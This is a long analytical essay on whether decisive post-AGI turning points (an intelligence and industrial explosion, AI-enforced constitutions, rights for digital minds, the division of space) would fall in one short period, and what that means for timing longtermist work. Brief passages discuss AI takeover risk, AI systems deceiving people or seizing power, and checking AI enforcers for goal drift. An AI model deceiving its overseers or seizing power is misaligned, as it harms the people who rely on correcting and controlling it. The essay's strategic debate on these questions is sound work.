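The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates, but for a broader milestone, when AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. These dates don't directly measure the pace of change after very general AI arrives, but they do suggest that the transition to it could be long. If AI companies automate their own research in the next few years, but AI doesn't outperform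 professionals in all the other occupations until the late 2040s, rapid change would begin about two decades before the milestone is reached.

### Science that has to wait for experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that equipment, manual work and slow trials will hold research back more and more as cognitive labour becomes more abundant. They still expect a century of progress in a decade, because overall progress depends on the average across fields. The average could rise that much even if particle physics and medicine made no progress, provided mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced fast enough. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI systems already produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics.

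Slow fields would probably speed up as well. AI researchers could reanalyse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to planning each experiment and analysing its results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

The point about averages is weaker than it looks. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that a field can shrink as a share of the economy because it has become so productive. American farming did this and now accounts for less than 1% of US output. A century's progress in mathematics might likewise add little to the economy once people had as much mathematics as they wanted. Progress could also average a hundred years across fields while rockets and medicines were only a decade ahead of where they would otherwise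 have been.

To allow for physical limits in general, they raise the necessary increase in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still easily exceeds. They credit Philip Trammell with a more worrying version of the objection. As AI researchers multiplied, a growing share of the remaining work would be experiments that have to follow one another, so extra researchers would help less and less. Amodei described the same limit in biology. Progress might then rise with the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate.

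With the logarithm, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. This is barely above the tenfold target, and it assumes that ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the case is no longer clear if they do. Under their own equation, the same increase would at first make progress more than 100,000 times as fast, so nearly all of their margin above the target depends on the shape of one curve. The data behind that curve come from a period when research effort grew about 20-fold, and nobody has observed the effect of a ten-million-fold increase.

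That makes their conclusion less secure than they suggest. But a speed-up of five or six times would still fit a century of scientific progress into twenty years or less, so science would move very fast even if the argument were wrong by a fairly large margin.

### Factories that build factories

Physical industry would speed up later than software. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, points out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI model as soon as it has trained one. Making millions of robots takes years, even with a perfect design.

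Davidson and Hadshar expect the change to begin with AI making human workers more productive. AI could watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and reorganise whole firms. They guess that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. If office workers who had lost their jobs to AI then doubled the manual workforce, output would be roughly ten times as high. This increase happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

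Robot factories that build more robots and factories come next. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $0.48 of value for every dollar of physical capital they used, so a factory system that put all its output into copying itself would double in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar lower this estimate to about one year because the factories would run day and night under very capable management.

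They also work out how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A humanoid robot might do $240,000 worth of manual work a year and cost $100,000 to build, which implies a doubling every five months. But the robots also need factories, which now take one or two years to build. Including this, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more cautious example, in which a factory needs two years to copy itself and a quarter of the factories make other goods, so the number of factories doubles every two and a half years.

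Binder also concludes from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. This estimate is hardly independent support, since Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the calculation based on physical capital.

Growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles, based on how costs fell in other industries. Suppose it takes three doublings and the first lasts a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. After just under six years there have been 18 doublings, and the next takes less than a week. The economy would reach that speed in about two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and in almost ten if it took five.

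Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the top speed of industrial growth. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so physical things with brains can copy themselves that fast. Industry would probably need nanotechnology, machines that build things on an atomic scale, to match them. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and argue that the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger in industry than in software. One reason is that twice as many automated factories can make twice as many goods even if nobody improves the design. But fruit flies are very different from chip factories, so these figures are better read as a limit than as a forecast.

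Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. At that rate, production would reach a billion a year in eight years. Epoch warns that this trend starts from a tiny base and considers four-legged robots, whose production doubles every ten months, a more reliable guide. At that pace, reaching a billion humanoids a year would take about thirteen years. In the most comparable cases, wartime surges in demand have sped up production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times, so a determined government might save several years. All these figures assume that people run the factories, and very capable AI managers would presumably do better.

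### Adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades even if AI methods improve quickly. Developers have to turn methods into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines before electric motors did much good. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, regulators and cautious users slow adoption further.

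There was still some support for this at the end of 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, and the report notes that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

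But these are the failures of AI that has not yet reached AGI. An AI system that matched skilled workers at everything could do much of the reorganising itself, and new firms could build their work around it from the start. AI companies can adopt their own models immediately. Slow adoption in ordinary life also does not rule out sudden changes in power, because an army could use a new weapon long before most hospitals had changed how they keep records.

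MacAskill and Moorhouse think competition would overcome much of the regulation too. If one country waived its permit requirements and let automated industry grow as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and its rivals could foresee this. The argument seems plausible for factories and power plants but less convincing for schools, courts or medical treatment, where a country gains much less by moving first and the people involved have to agree to the change.

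### Months, years or decades

For software, the period could last only months. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that an increase in effective computing power as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 takes just over four years at the 2025 pace, two years at twice that pace, and about five months at ten times that pace. Several such increases could fit into a year if the feedback loop works, which they rate at about even odds. If it does not, and training runs reach their physical limits, one such increase might take most of a decade.

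A century of scientific progress would take years, and five to twenty years covers most of the range between the optimistic equation and a fairly severe bottleneck. There might be a delay of a few years at the start before extra research effort produced usable technology.

Industrial growth will probably take most of a decade to look explosive, because building the first generations of robots will take about as long as it would today. Changes that ordinary people and institutions have to adopt would quite possibly still take decades.

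Very fast change after AGI is plausible, but only software is likely to change fast enough to fit within months. Expecting everything to happen within months requires believing that AI could invent something like advanced nanotechnology without first building a large industrial base. Forethought mentions this possibility but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

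## Which lasting decisions would arrive together

Early and late turning points would fall in one short period only if technology advanced quickly, its arrival promptly triggered the major later decisions, and people settled each one quickly and in a way that is hard to undo. The usual examples of such decisions are constitutions, the rights of digital minds and the division of space. They differ a good deal in how soon technology would trigger them and in how quickly and lastingly people would settle them.

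### Constitutions that AI enforces

The first constitutional decision could come when a project builds AGI, or slightly before, because someone has to choose the rules the system will follow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, argues that the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board final authority, even over changes to the rules. If a large intelligence explosion then put the project far ahead of everyone else, a board that started out managing an engineering project could end up governing the world.

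For that to happen, the explosion would have to be fast, long and concentrated in one place. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could watch it and take control by force. Rival countries could hold back a government project by threatening war or withholding parts it needs to make chips. If competitors catch up quickly, governments may carry on much as before.

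Rulers have always lost power eventually. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could change this by making it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. MacAskill gives a short version of the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Imagine that one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It could proceed in four steps:

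1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement. For example, all military and police robots obey the constitution, stop anyone from building robots that don't, and refer disputes to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
4. It restarts the original version from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the daily work still have the goals they began with.

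MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it. The founders could also prepare their AGI by discussing a huge number of awkward cases with it.

Storing the AGI accurately is easier than keeping its values stable. If an institution keeps three copies of some data and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. But even a perfectly stored AGI could change its values as it learns about the world. For important decisions, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them argue. If some idea kept changing the copies' values, a very cautious institution could shield them from it, or even halt philosophy altogether.

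Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and about resisting disasters and rebels are solid, but they are less sure that engineers could align the AGI and prevent all drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They mostly discuss what people could build and say little about how many would want to build it.

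A constitution that nobody can overthrow might not be possible as soon as AGI arrives. Engineers might need more time to develop AI with sufficiently stable goals, and somebody would have to manufacture a large force of loyal machines. Control of the leading project could change hands within months, but establishing such a constitution would probably take years.

Countries could make lasting decisions without a world ruler. A single country could entrench its own constitution, and two rivals could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would obey it. To verify this, they would have to understand how AI systems work internally far better than anyone does now.

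Part of the constitutional decision may be better made before AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that, as long as nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one side has won, it has much less reason to share.

The same technology could keep a constitution open to change. An institution could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as votes or moral reflection. Forethought's note on world government recommends an explicitly interim arrangement for the first AGI project, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. But nobody outside an all-powerful project could make it keep the agreement. An AGI that can enforce a constitution forever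 could presumably enforce an expiry date too, but only if its makers build that in before they grow used to power.

### From ten years in power to permanent rule

A government can start entrenching itself long before it has all of this machinery. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a new world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they will last another 20, and during those 20 they find a way to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues described much the same process earlier, and noted that it spreads out the cost and lets rulers start before they know exactly what they want to make permanent.

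Leaders can hold power indefinitely this way only if each term is safer than the last as well as longer. If they have a 90% chance of keeping power through each term, their chance of keeping it through ten terms, about 10,000 years, is only 35%. But if the risk of losing power halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

Loyal automated forces could plausibly reduce the risk that much, because coups usually depend on soldiers or officials changing sides. Longer lives would probably extend dictators' rule only modestly. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

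The first ten years after AGI matter most for the claim that early and late turning points would fall in one short period. At a tenfold speed-up, those years would contain a century's worth of inventions, so the leaders who took power around the arrival of AGI might still be in power when digital minds became common and the first factories opened in space. They would then decide questions unrelated to how they had gained power.

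A dominant institution might set policy on space and digital minds without any debate, even if it only meant to protect itself. According to Finnveden and colleagues, it may have to stop people from leaving for unclaimed parts of space, where they could build a rival power. It might also test its AI guardians constantly and reset them to earlier versions, which would be seriously unethical if the guardians were anything like human minds.

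This is a stronger reason to expect clustering than the speed of invention alone. But MacAskill's idea also implies that some hinges come much earlier. He suggests that escape velocity may already be possible, and that the American founders might turn out to have achieved it. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into institutions that AGI enforces, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time. A decisive choice about the far future would then have come in the 1780s, which is hard to fit into one short period around AGI.

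### Votes for minds that can be copied

No single event forces a decision about digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to sell AI companions and assistants that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Developers also have an economic reason to train AI systems to deny being sentient or to say they like serving people. Both pressures can build before AGI. Once AI systems do much of the world's work, courts and legislatures will have to consider whether those systems can own property, sign contracts or sue.

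Countries could take years over these questions and reach different answers. But digital minds have no legal rights by default, so if some of them can suffer, a parliament that waits ten years for better science could leave an enormous number of them without protection.

Giving digital minds the right to vote is the hardest decision to reverse, because they can be copied. If a country had 50 million human voters and gave the vote to 1,000 digital citizens who doubled in number every month, the digital voters would outnumber the humans after 16 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if every copy of an AI system had a vote, the digital beings that multiplied fastest would end up in charge. If companies or governments controlled the copying, power would go to whoever had the most computers.

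The makers of digital minds can also choose what those minds prefer. A political party could create voters who sincerely agreed with everything in its programme, and a dictator could create a population that approved of the regime. MacAskill notes that the regime would not need to spy on citizens who were certain never to rebel. Once humans had become a small minority, they could hardly vote to undo a rule that had seemed fair at first, so it might be irreversible within two years.

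A refusal to grant rights could last just as long. If developers removed every sign of discontent from their systems, people would lose some of the evidence that might have changed their minds. Industries that relied on unpaid digital workers would presumably oppose reform.

One way to keep the question open is to stop population growth from changing the balance of power. In its note on world government, Forethought recommends giving each member country a fixed number of votes, weighted roughly by population at the start, so that none can take over by rapidly adding citizens, digital or biological. The problem is that citizens' influence can become very unequal later. If a country keeps 10% of the votes while its share of the total population falls from 10% to 0.1%, each of its citizens has 100 times the average influence.

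Governments could also grant some protections first and voting rights later. MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for letting digital minds hold property, make contracts and sue, and for a right to leave bad conditions permanently, so that nobody can reload a copy that has objected. They don't recommend granting as many rights as possible, since wealth and legal freedom could help AI systems gain control. But AI systems that can pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive people or seize power. Rights for digital minds are therefore part of the early turning point as well as a late one, and society probably couldn't postpone all decisions about them until it had settled who controls AI.

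That is good evidence that technology triggers the later decisions, but there is less support for the premise that people would settle them soon and for good. A digital mind's right to hold property or to leave bad conditions could change many times, as labour law has. The main irreversible change would be the political power that digital minds or their owners gain in the meantime.

### Dividing space and settling it

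Competition over space would begin within the solar system. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and asteroids contain large amounts of materials that are scarce on Earth. A country or company that built the first self-expanding industry off Earth could therefore come to dominate the others without attacking them. This could happen once automated factories work in space, probably some years into the industrial explosion.

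Sending something to other stars may not take long to arrange. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. In its scenario, a swarm of solar collectors made from the planet Mercury surrounds the Sun. One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would power the first mining and launch material for more collectors. Those collectors would send energy back to speed up the mining, and the whole planet would be used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

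The 31-year estimate depends heavily on the assumption that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. If it took one year, the other assumptions would imply a total of roughly ten years. Both figures leave out the time needed to develop the technology and get the first machines to Mercury.

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how long the finished swarm would take to power the launches. That time depends on how the probes slow down at their destinations and on the weight of the "seed", the part that builds everything else after it arrives.

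| Rocket used for braking | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Launch time with a 30-gram seed | Launch time with a 500-tonne seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |

The famous six-hour figure therefore assumes a seed of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this weight by comparing the seed to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grow into an oak, but nobody knows how to make such a machine. The 500-tonne figure comes from a deliberately conservative 1980 design. Even probes that heavy would not delay the first departures much once the swarm was running. Launching one at half the speed of light would use about two minutes of the swarm's output,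 so launching one to each of the nearest hundred stars would take a few hours.

Probes would take far longer to reach their destinations than to launch. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach the ten closest star systems in about a decade, but would take 30 billion years to reach most of the reachable galaxies. People might therefore divide up space within a few decades of AGI, long before anyone could settle more than a tiny part of it.

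The initial division of star systems would matter a great deal if first owners can keep what they take. MacAskill describes a few ways to divide them. Under a finders-keepers rule, the groups that are strongest when settlement begins would end up with nearly everything, while an auction would favour whoever is richest at the time. Governments could instead agree on a principle of fair division, but they might choose a bad one. Later owners could trade or give away star systems, although the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial division.

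All of these decisions could be made before the technology exists. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stayed in force, effectively unchanged, for almost 60 years. A treaty signed before AGI could set the terms for everything afterward, or rich and powerful actors could ignore it once the stakes were high enough.

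A probe launch is harder to reverse than a treaty, because nobody who starts later has much hope of overtaking a probe that leaves at close to the speed of light. But the people who send it don't have to decide in advance what it will do with its destination. In MacAskill's sketch, the machines build radio telescopes on arrival so that they can receive further instructions. A probe could claim a star ten light years away and wait while people at home argued about how to use it, and new instructions would take only ten years to arrive. An early launch could therefore settle who gets the star while leaving its use open for as long as the owners wanted.

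### Could first owners hold on to their stars?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems are probably easier to defend than to attack. Attacks across such great distances take a lot of resources, and the distances also leave less to fight over. A defender could also surround a system with a cloud of dust, which would almost certainly destroy anything that arrived at close to light speed. They say they know of no standard treatment of the question and that popular fiction suggests the opposite.

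Wiblin gives a more detailed argument based on AI researcher Beren Millidge's essay about a war between two neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart. Each side has the most advanced technology possible and uses the energy of every star in its galaxy.

A giant laser's beam would arrive without warning and could destroy a planet in a tiny fraction of a second. But attackers would see their targets where they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so anything that moved unpredictably would be almost impossible to hit. Missiles could steer towards their targets, but defenders might have as much as 250,000 years of warning and would only need to push the missiles slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake for thousands of years, and defenders would be able to see its exhaust.

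Such a war looks hopeless for the attacker, so the argument works well for mature civilisations in different galaxies. The collapse claim needs it to work for the first settlements around nearby stars, where it is much weaker. An attacker five light years away has information that is only five years old, and its laser beam takes five years to arrive. Wiblin himself says that defence depends on spreading out into a huge number of moving habitats, and that a civilisation gathered around a few predictable objects, as new settlements would be, is extremely vulnerable.

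So the first division of space might be least secure in its early decades, which is when people would make it permanent under the collapse claim. New weapons could also upset the balance between attack and defence, as they did after earlier periods when castles or trenches favoured defenders. In that case, the hinge would last until the settlers had spread out enough to be safe. According to Wiblin, the whole land grab would take a few million years, which is brief for a galaxy but leaves a lot of time for the owners to change.

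### How much would stay open

MacAskill's own estimate is hard to reconcile with full collapse. He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, and two thirds of it would remain. The standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread, would fall by only about 18%.

MacAskill cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that gave a 90% chance of AGI by 2100. If AGI always settled everything soon after it arrived, variance should fall by about 90%, much more than a third. Even if the whole reduction comes from the futures with AGI, a one-third reduction overall means an average reduction of about 37% in those futures.

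The same average can describe very different cases, though. There might be a one-in-three chance that people settle everything this century and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing, or every possible future might become somewhat more predictable. In the first case, money saved for later turning points would be useless if everything was settled, whereas in the second there would always be something left to influence. The estimate is also MacAskill's personal judgement and does not come from a model. Some of the remaining variance could come from facts that nobody can change, such as whether there are aliens nearby.

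He attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover, so in his view the kinds of decisions that make up the late hinges matter a great deal. But he counts everything that happens by 2100. A constitution in the 2030s and a division of space in the 2080s would both contribute to his third, even though they are decades apart and a donor could easily tell them apart.

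Slow moral change is one late turning point that could fall outside the short period. Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If people neither live indefinitely nor fix their children's values, a change of generation still takes decades, however fast technology moves. Finnveden and colleagues describe societies that reflect for hundreds of years and gradually become surer of their values, without locking them in at any one moment. Fast digital minds might make this reflection much shorter, but only if humans were willing to accept their conclusions.

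Renegotiation could also produce later turning points, though the earlier ones would limit them. If the members of an interim world government met again after ten years, each would arrive with the votes, wealth and territory that the first agreement gave it. A country with 30% of the votes could bargain for changes that a country with none could not propose. The first agreement would therefore determine who takes part and how much power they have, but they could still choose something that nobody had in mind at the start.

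The last turning point might be contact between distant settlements. Two groups that left Earth with the same constitution could meet a million years later with quite different ideas about how to apply it. Finnveden and colleagues think stable institutions could prepare for this by giving every expedition the same procedure for settling disputes, in which case the early choice would govern even that meeting. They make an exception for alien civilisations, which would not have agreed to the procedure and might be stronger than the settlers. According to the best models they know of, the first such encounter is probably billions of years away.

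## Does a short period remove the choice of when to act?

The last premise of the collapse claim is that the timing of action matters only if the hinges are far apart. Suppose the other three premises hold better than the evidence suggests. AGI arrives in January 2032, and by the end of 2033 people have settled who controls it, what rights digital minds have and who owns which parts of space. It may seem that anyone who cares about those decisions should start work now.

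Whether to save money depends partly on returns, which might be unusually high around an intelligence explosion. Nobody can store work or attention, so the closest alternative to saving them is to spend time now on something that makes later work more valuable, such as learning a subject, training other people or building an organisation.

### When every hinge falls within a lifetime

The premise is strongest on a scale of generations. MacAskill's plan of passing growing resources to people who live a century or more from now fails completely if the last great decision comes in 2033, because those people would be richer and wiser than we are but would have nothing decisive left to influence.

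A short period would rule out projects that need decades to produce their benefits. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* (2020) lists several, including better voting systems, less corruption, and education that leads people to take long-term welfare seriously. He thought such work might return ten times the resources put in after 20 years and 1,000 times after 60. None of it would produce those returns by 2033, so patient longtermists who accepted that date as the deadline would have to drop it and support much the same work as urgent longtermists.

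The collapse claim is right about the choice between our generation and later ones. But the argument for patience also applies within a single generation. MacAskill counts "ourselves at later times" among the people who might receive our resources, and someone in 2026 can prepare to act in 2031.

The premise also has a gap, because compression puts the hinges close to one another but not necessarily close to the present. If all of them fell between 2045 and 2047, longtermists would have almost two decades to recruit and study first, and some of Cotton-Barratt's slow projects would produce results in time.

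### What a few months of waiting can buy

The other argument for patience is that people who act later know more. For example, an official in January 2033 might have to recommend a rule on voting rights for digital minds. With the odds from MacAskill's example, she would have a 60% chance of choosing well then and, with better AI advice, an 80% chance by July. If a good decision is worth 1 unit and a bad one nothing, acting in January is worth 0.6 units and waiting could be worth 0.8.

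Somebody else may settle the matter while the official waits. If the chance of this is q, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − q), which beats 0.6 only when q is below 25%. If the risk is 5% a month, there is a 77% chance that the matter is still open after five months, so waiting is worth 0.62. After six months the chance is 74% and waiting is worth 0.59. The official should therefore wait if the better advice comes in June, but act in January if it won't come until July.

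Speed alone does not change this result. If everything happened twice as fast, the advice would take three months instead of six and the monthly risk would be nearly 10%, so she would face the same choice. Her decision depends on whether advice improves faster than opportunities disappear.

The opportunities can also change. In another of MacAskill's examples, the best thing you can do today is worth 1 unit, and a later person has a 50% chance of an option worth 2 and a 50% chance of nothing better than 0.5. Waiting is worth 1.25 on average. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, waiting is worth 0.65, so acting today is better. Options could improve or worsen within months of AGI. AI might make it possible to verify a treaty in the spring, and a rival's space launch might make the treaty pointless by the autumn.

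The improvement from 60% to 80% is only an assumption, though. AI in late 2026 is much better at engineering than at judgement, and if that continues, new technology could arrive well before good advice about it. Better advice also helps only if people listen to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already consult impartial experts, yet they choose advisers partly for loyalty, personal acquaintance and ideology. An official gains nothing by waiting six months for better AI advice if she then picks the AI adviser that agrees with her.

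### Counting back from each decision

Every piece of work has a lead time, which is how long it takes before it can have its effect. Suppose that preparing a safety test for the first AGI takes two months and negotiating a treaty on space takes five years. If AGI arrives in January 2032, engineers can wait until November 2031 to start on the test. If governments divide up space in December 2033, diplomats have to start on the treaty by December 2028. The diplomats must begin almost three years before the engineers, even though their deadline is nearly two years later.

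If the division of space came fifty years after AGI, diplomats could wait to see how the arrival of AGI went before they began work on it. If both came in one short period, they would lose that option, so the timing of slow work would matter more, not less as the premise implies.

AI might not shorten these lead times much. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would dramatically speed up the negotiation of new treaties and institutions. People also learn slowly, so leaders who stay in charge will rely heavily on what they knew beforehand. Politicians usually serve for years, and finding a new chief executive can take months or longer, so whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives could remain there for most of the period. Voters and company boards who want more responsible leaders would have to choose them in advance.

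The staff of AI companies may have even less time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain red lines. The researchers will lose most of this influence once AI automates their work, which could happen before the first hinge.

In his 2020 chapter, MacAskill gave a reason to be wary of projects with long lead times. Altruists who care about the distant future normally have an advantage in slow projects, because few other people want to fund them. When technology changes quickly, nobody can plan that far ahead with much confidence, so the advantage shrinks or disappears.

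Toby Ord is more hopeful. In *Broad timelines* (2026), he considers whether he still has time to write another book, which would need about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that if your best option ignoring AI takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be your best option about half the time once you allow for AI.

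This calculation depends heavily on the forecast. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. One commenter on his essay gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, which by the same reasoning would remove about half the book's value. Ord treats a book that comes out after transformative AI as too late, but if some of the big decisions were still a year or two off, the book could miss the earlier ones and still be in time for those.

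### What can be left to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think we can leave almost all of this work to aligned superintelligence, but they accept that some kinds can wait until after AGI. For example, if AI is about to become far better at finding new drugs, a chemist who looks for drug candidates by hand makes a difference only until then. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, since both will probably come late, though they would like at least a few people to become experts.

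They then ask whether a problem will arrive before AI that can solve it. Attempts to seize power are a clear example. People who already hold some power and have willing AI helpers could take over a country more easily than AI could on its own, so they could probably succeed earlier. They would then control the superintelligence that might have restored the balance of power. AI could also damage public debate before anyone has AI that can govern such uses well.

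The best chance to deal with a late problem sometimes comes early. For example, the norms that countries are now forming on autonomous weapons could affect how large a drone army each of them builds later. Long lead times also make the best chance to act come earlier, as with the space treaty.

Early work can also change the AI help that people get later. People can collect data and write clear questions in advance so that useful AI advice comes sooner. In an intelligence explosion, getting that advice a few months earlier could mean an enormous amount of extra AI labour. They can also set standards for whether AI advisers flatter or challenge their users, and try to make sure that more than a handful of leaders have access to these advisers.

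*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), a Forethought essay, turns this into a stricter rule for research on AI strategy. It recommends "punting", or postponing, any question about the later stages of AI unless there is a particular reason to hurry. Researchers should concentrate on the period before the world's capacity for such research reaches 100 times today's level. The essay's guess is that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Questions that could wait include how to divide galaxies, what laws would suit superintelligent agents and exactly how companies should respond when AI systems report feelings. The essay adds that waiting will keep bringing more and better thinking even deep into an intelligence explosion, so there will be reasons to postpone some questions throughout.

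This looks inconsistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want preparation on space governance now, and with Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, which lists space governance among its current work. Much of the conflict disappears if we divide space governance into separate tasks. Diplomats may soon set precedents about who can claim what in space that could last for decades, but a detailed plan for sharing out galaxies can wait for better advisers.

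One reader objected in a comment on the essay that nobody can be sure the extra research will come in time. An AI company might keep its best tools to itself, or AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does over 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, leaving early work worth less than 1% of its usual value. Early work then keeps about half its expected value, or about a tenth if the chance is 90%. Some people are many times better suited to one topic than to another, so even a large loss of value wouldn't always be a reason to switch topics.

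The essay's side replied that a chance above 90% is often reasonable, just as people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon. The commenter doubted that many questions are so safe to leave. A discount seems better than a strict rule, because working on a question too early wastes some effort, but someone who wrongly leaves it for later may find that the decision has already gone badly. Another reader noted that strategy is almost pure thinking, and that postponing work on something like biological monitoring is riskier because it may have delays that no amount of thinking removes.

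### A bargain that needs ignorance

Waiting to learn more would be a mistake for some agreements, such as the deal MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for the United States and China, in which whichever country reaches superintelligence first respects the other's sovereignty and shares the benefits. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources gives a country the same average share as a 20% chance of all of them, but the first fifth would do far more for its people than the last fifth.

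The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra resources lose value as a country gains more of them. Suppose each country values a share of resources at the square root of that share. For a country with a 20% chance of winning everything, that chance is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4% (√0.04 = 0.2). Its rival, with an 80% chance of winning, would accept 64% (√0.64 = 0.8). Together they need 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over.

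If one side's chance of winning is p, the amount left to bargain over is 2p(1 − p). That is 50% in an even race, 18% when the favourite has a 90% chance, 2% at 99%, and zero once the race is over.

Overconfidence could prevent a deal much earlier. If both governments believe they have a 90% chance of winning, each will insist on a share of at least 81%, and no division can satisfy both. With these values, a deal is impossible once each side puts its own chance above about 71%. A deal would also be harder to reach if one government mainly wanted to deprive the other of power. The hardest part may be that the winner would have to keep its promise when nobody could force it to.

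The same reasoning applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it. The opportunity to agree on limits closes as people learn who is likely to win, which could happen years before AGI or only a few weeks before.

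### Preparing for 2027, 2035 or 2045

How much time is left for any of this depends on when the period begins, and even people who expect AI soon are quite unsure about that. Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster known for early dates. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution implies a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

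Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People sometimes argue that work aimed at the earliest date does the most good, because it is more neglected and the risk of AI takeover is higher. MacAskill and Taylor call the good that a strategy would do in a given scenario its leverage, and leave aside how likely each scenario is. They distinguish two kinds of impact:

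- Takeover impact = reduction in the chance of AI takeover × value of the future if there is no takeover
- Trajectory impact = increase in the value of a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

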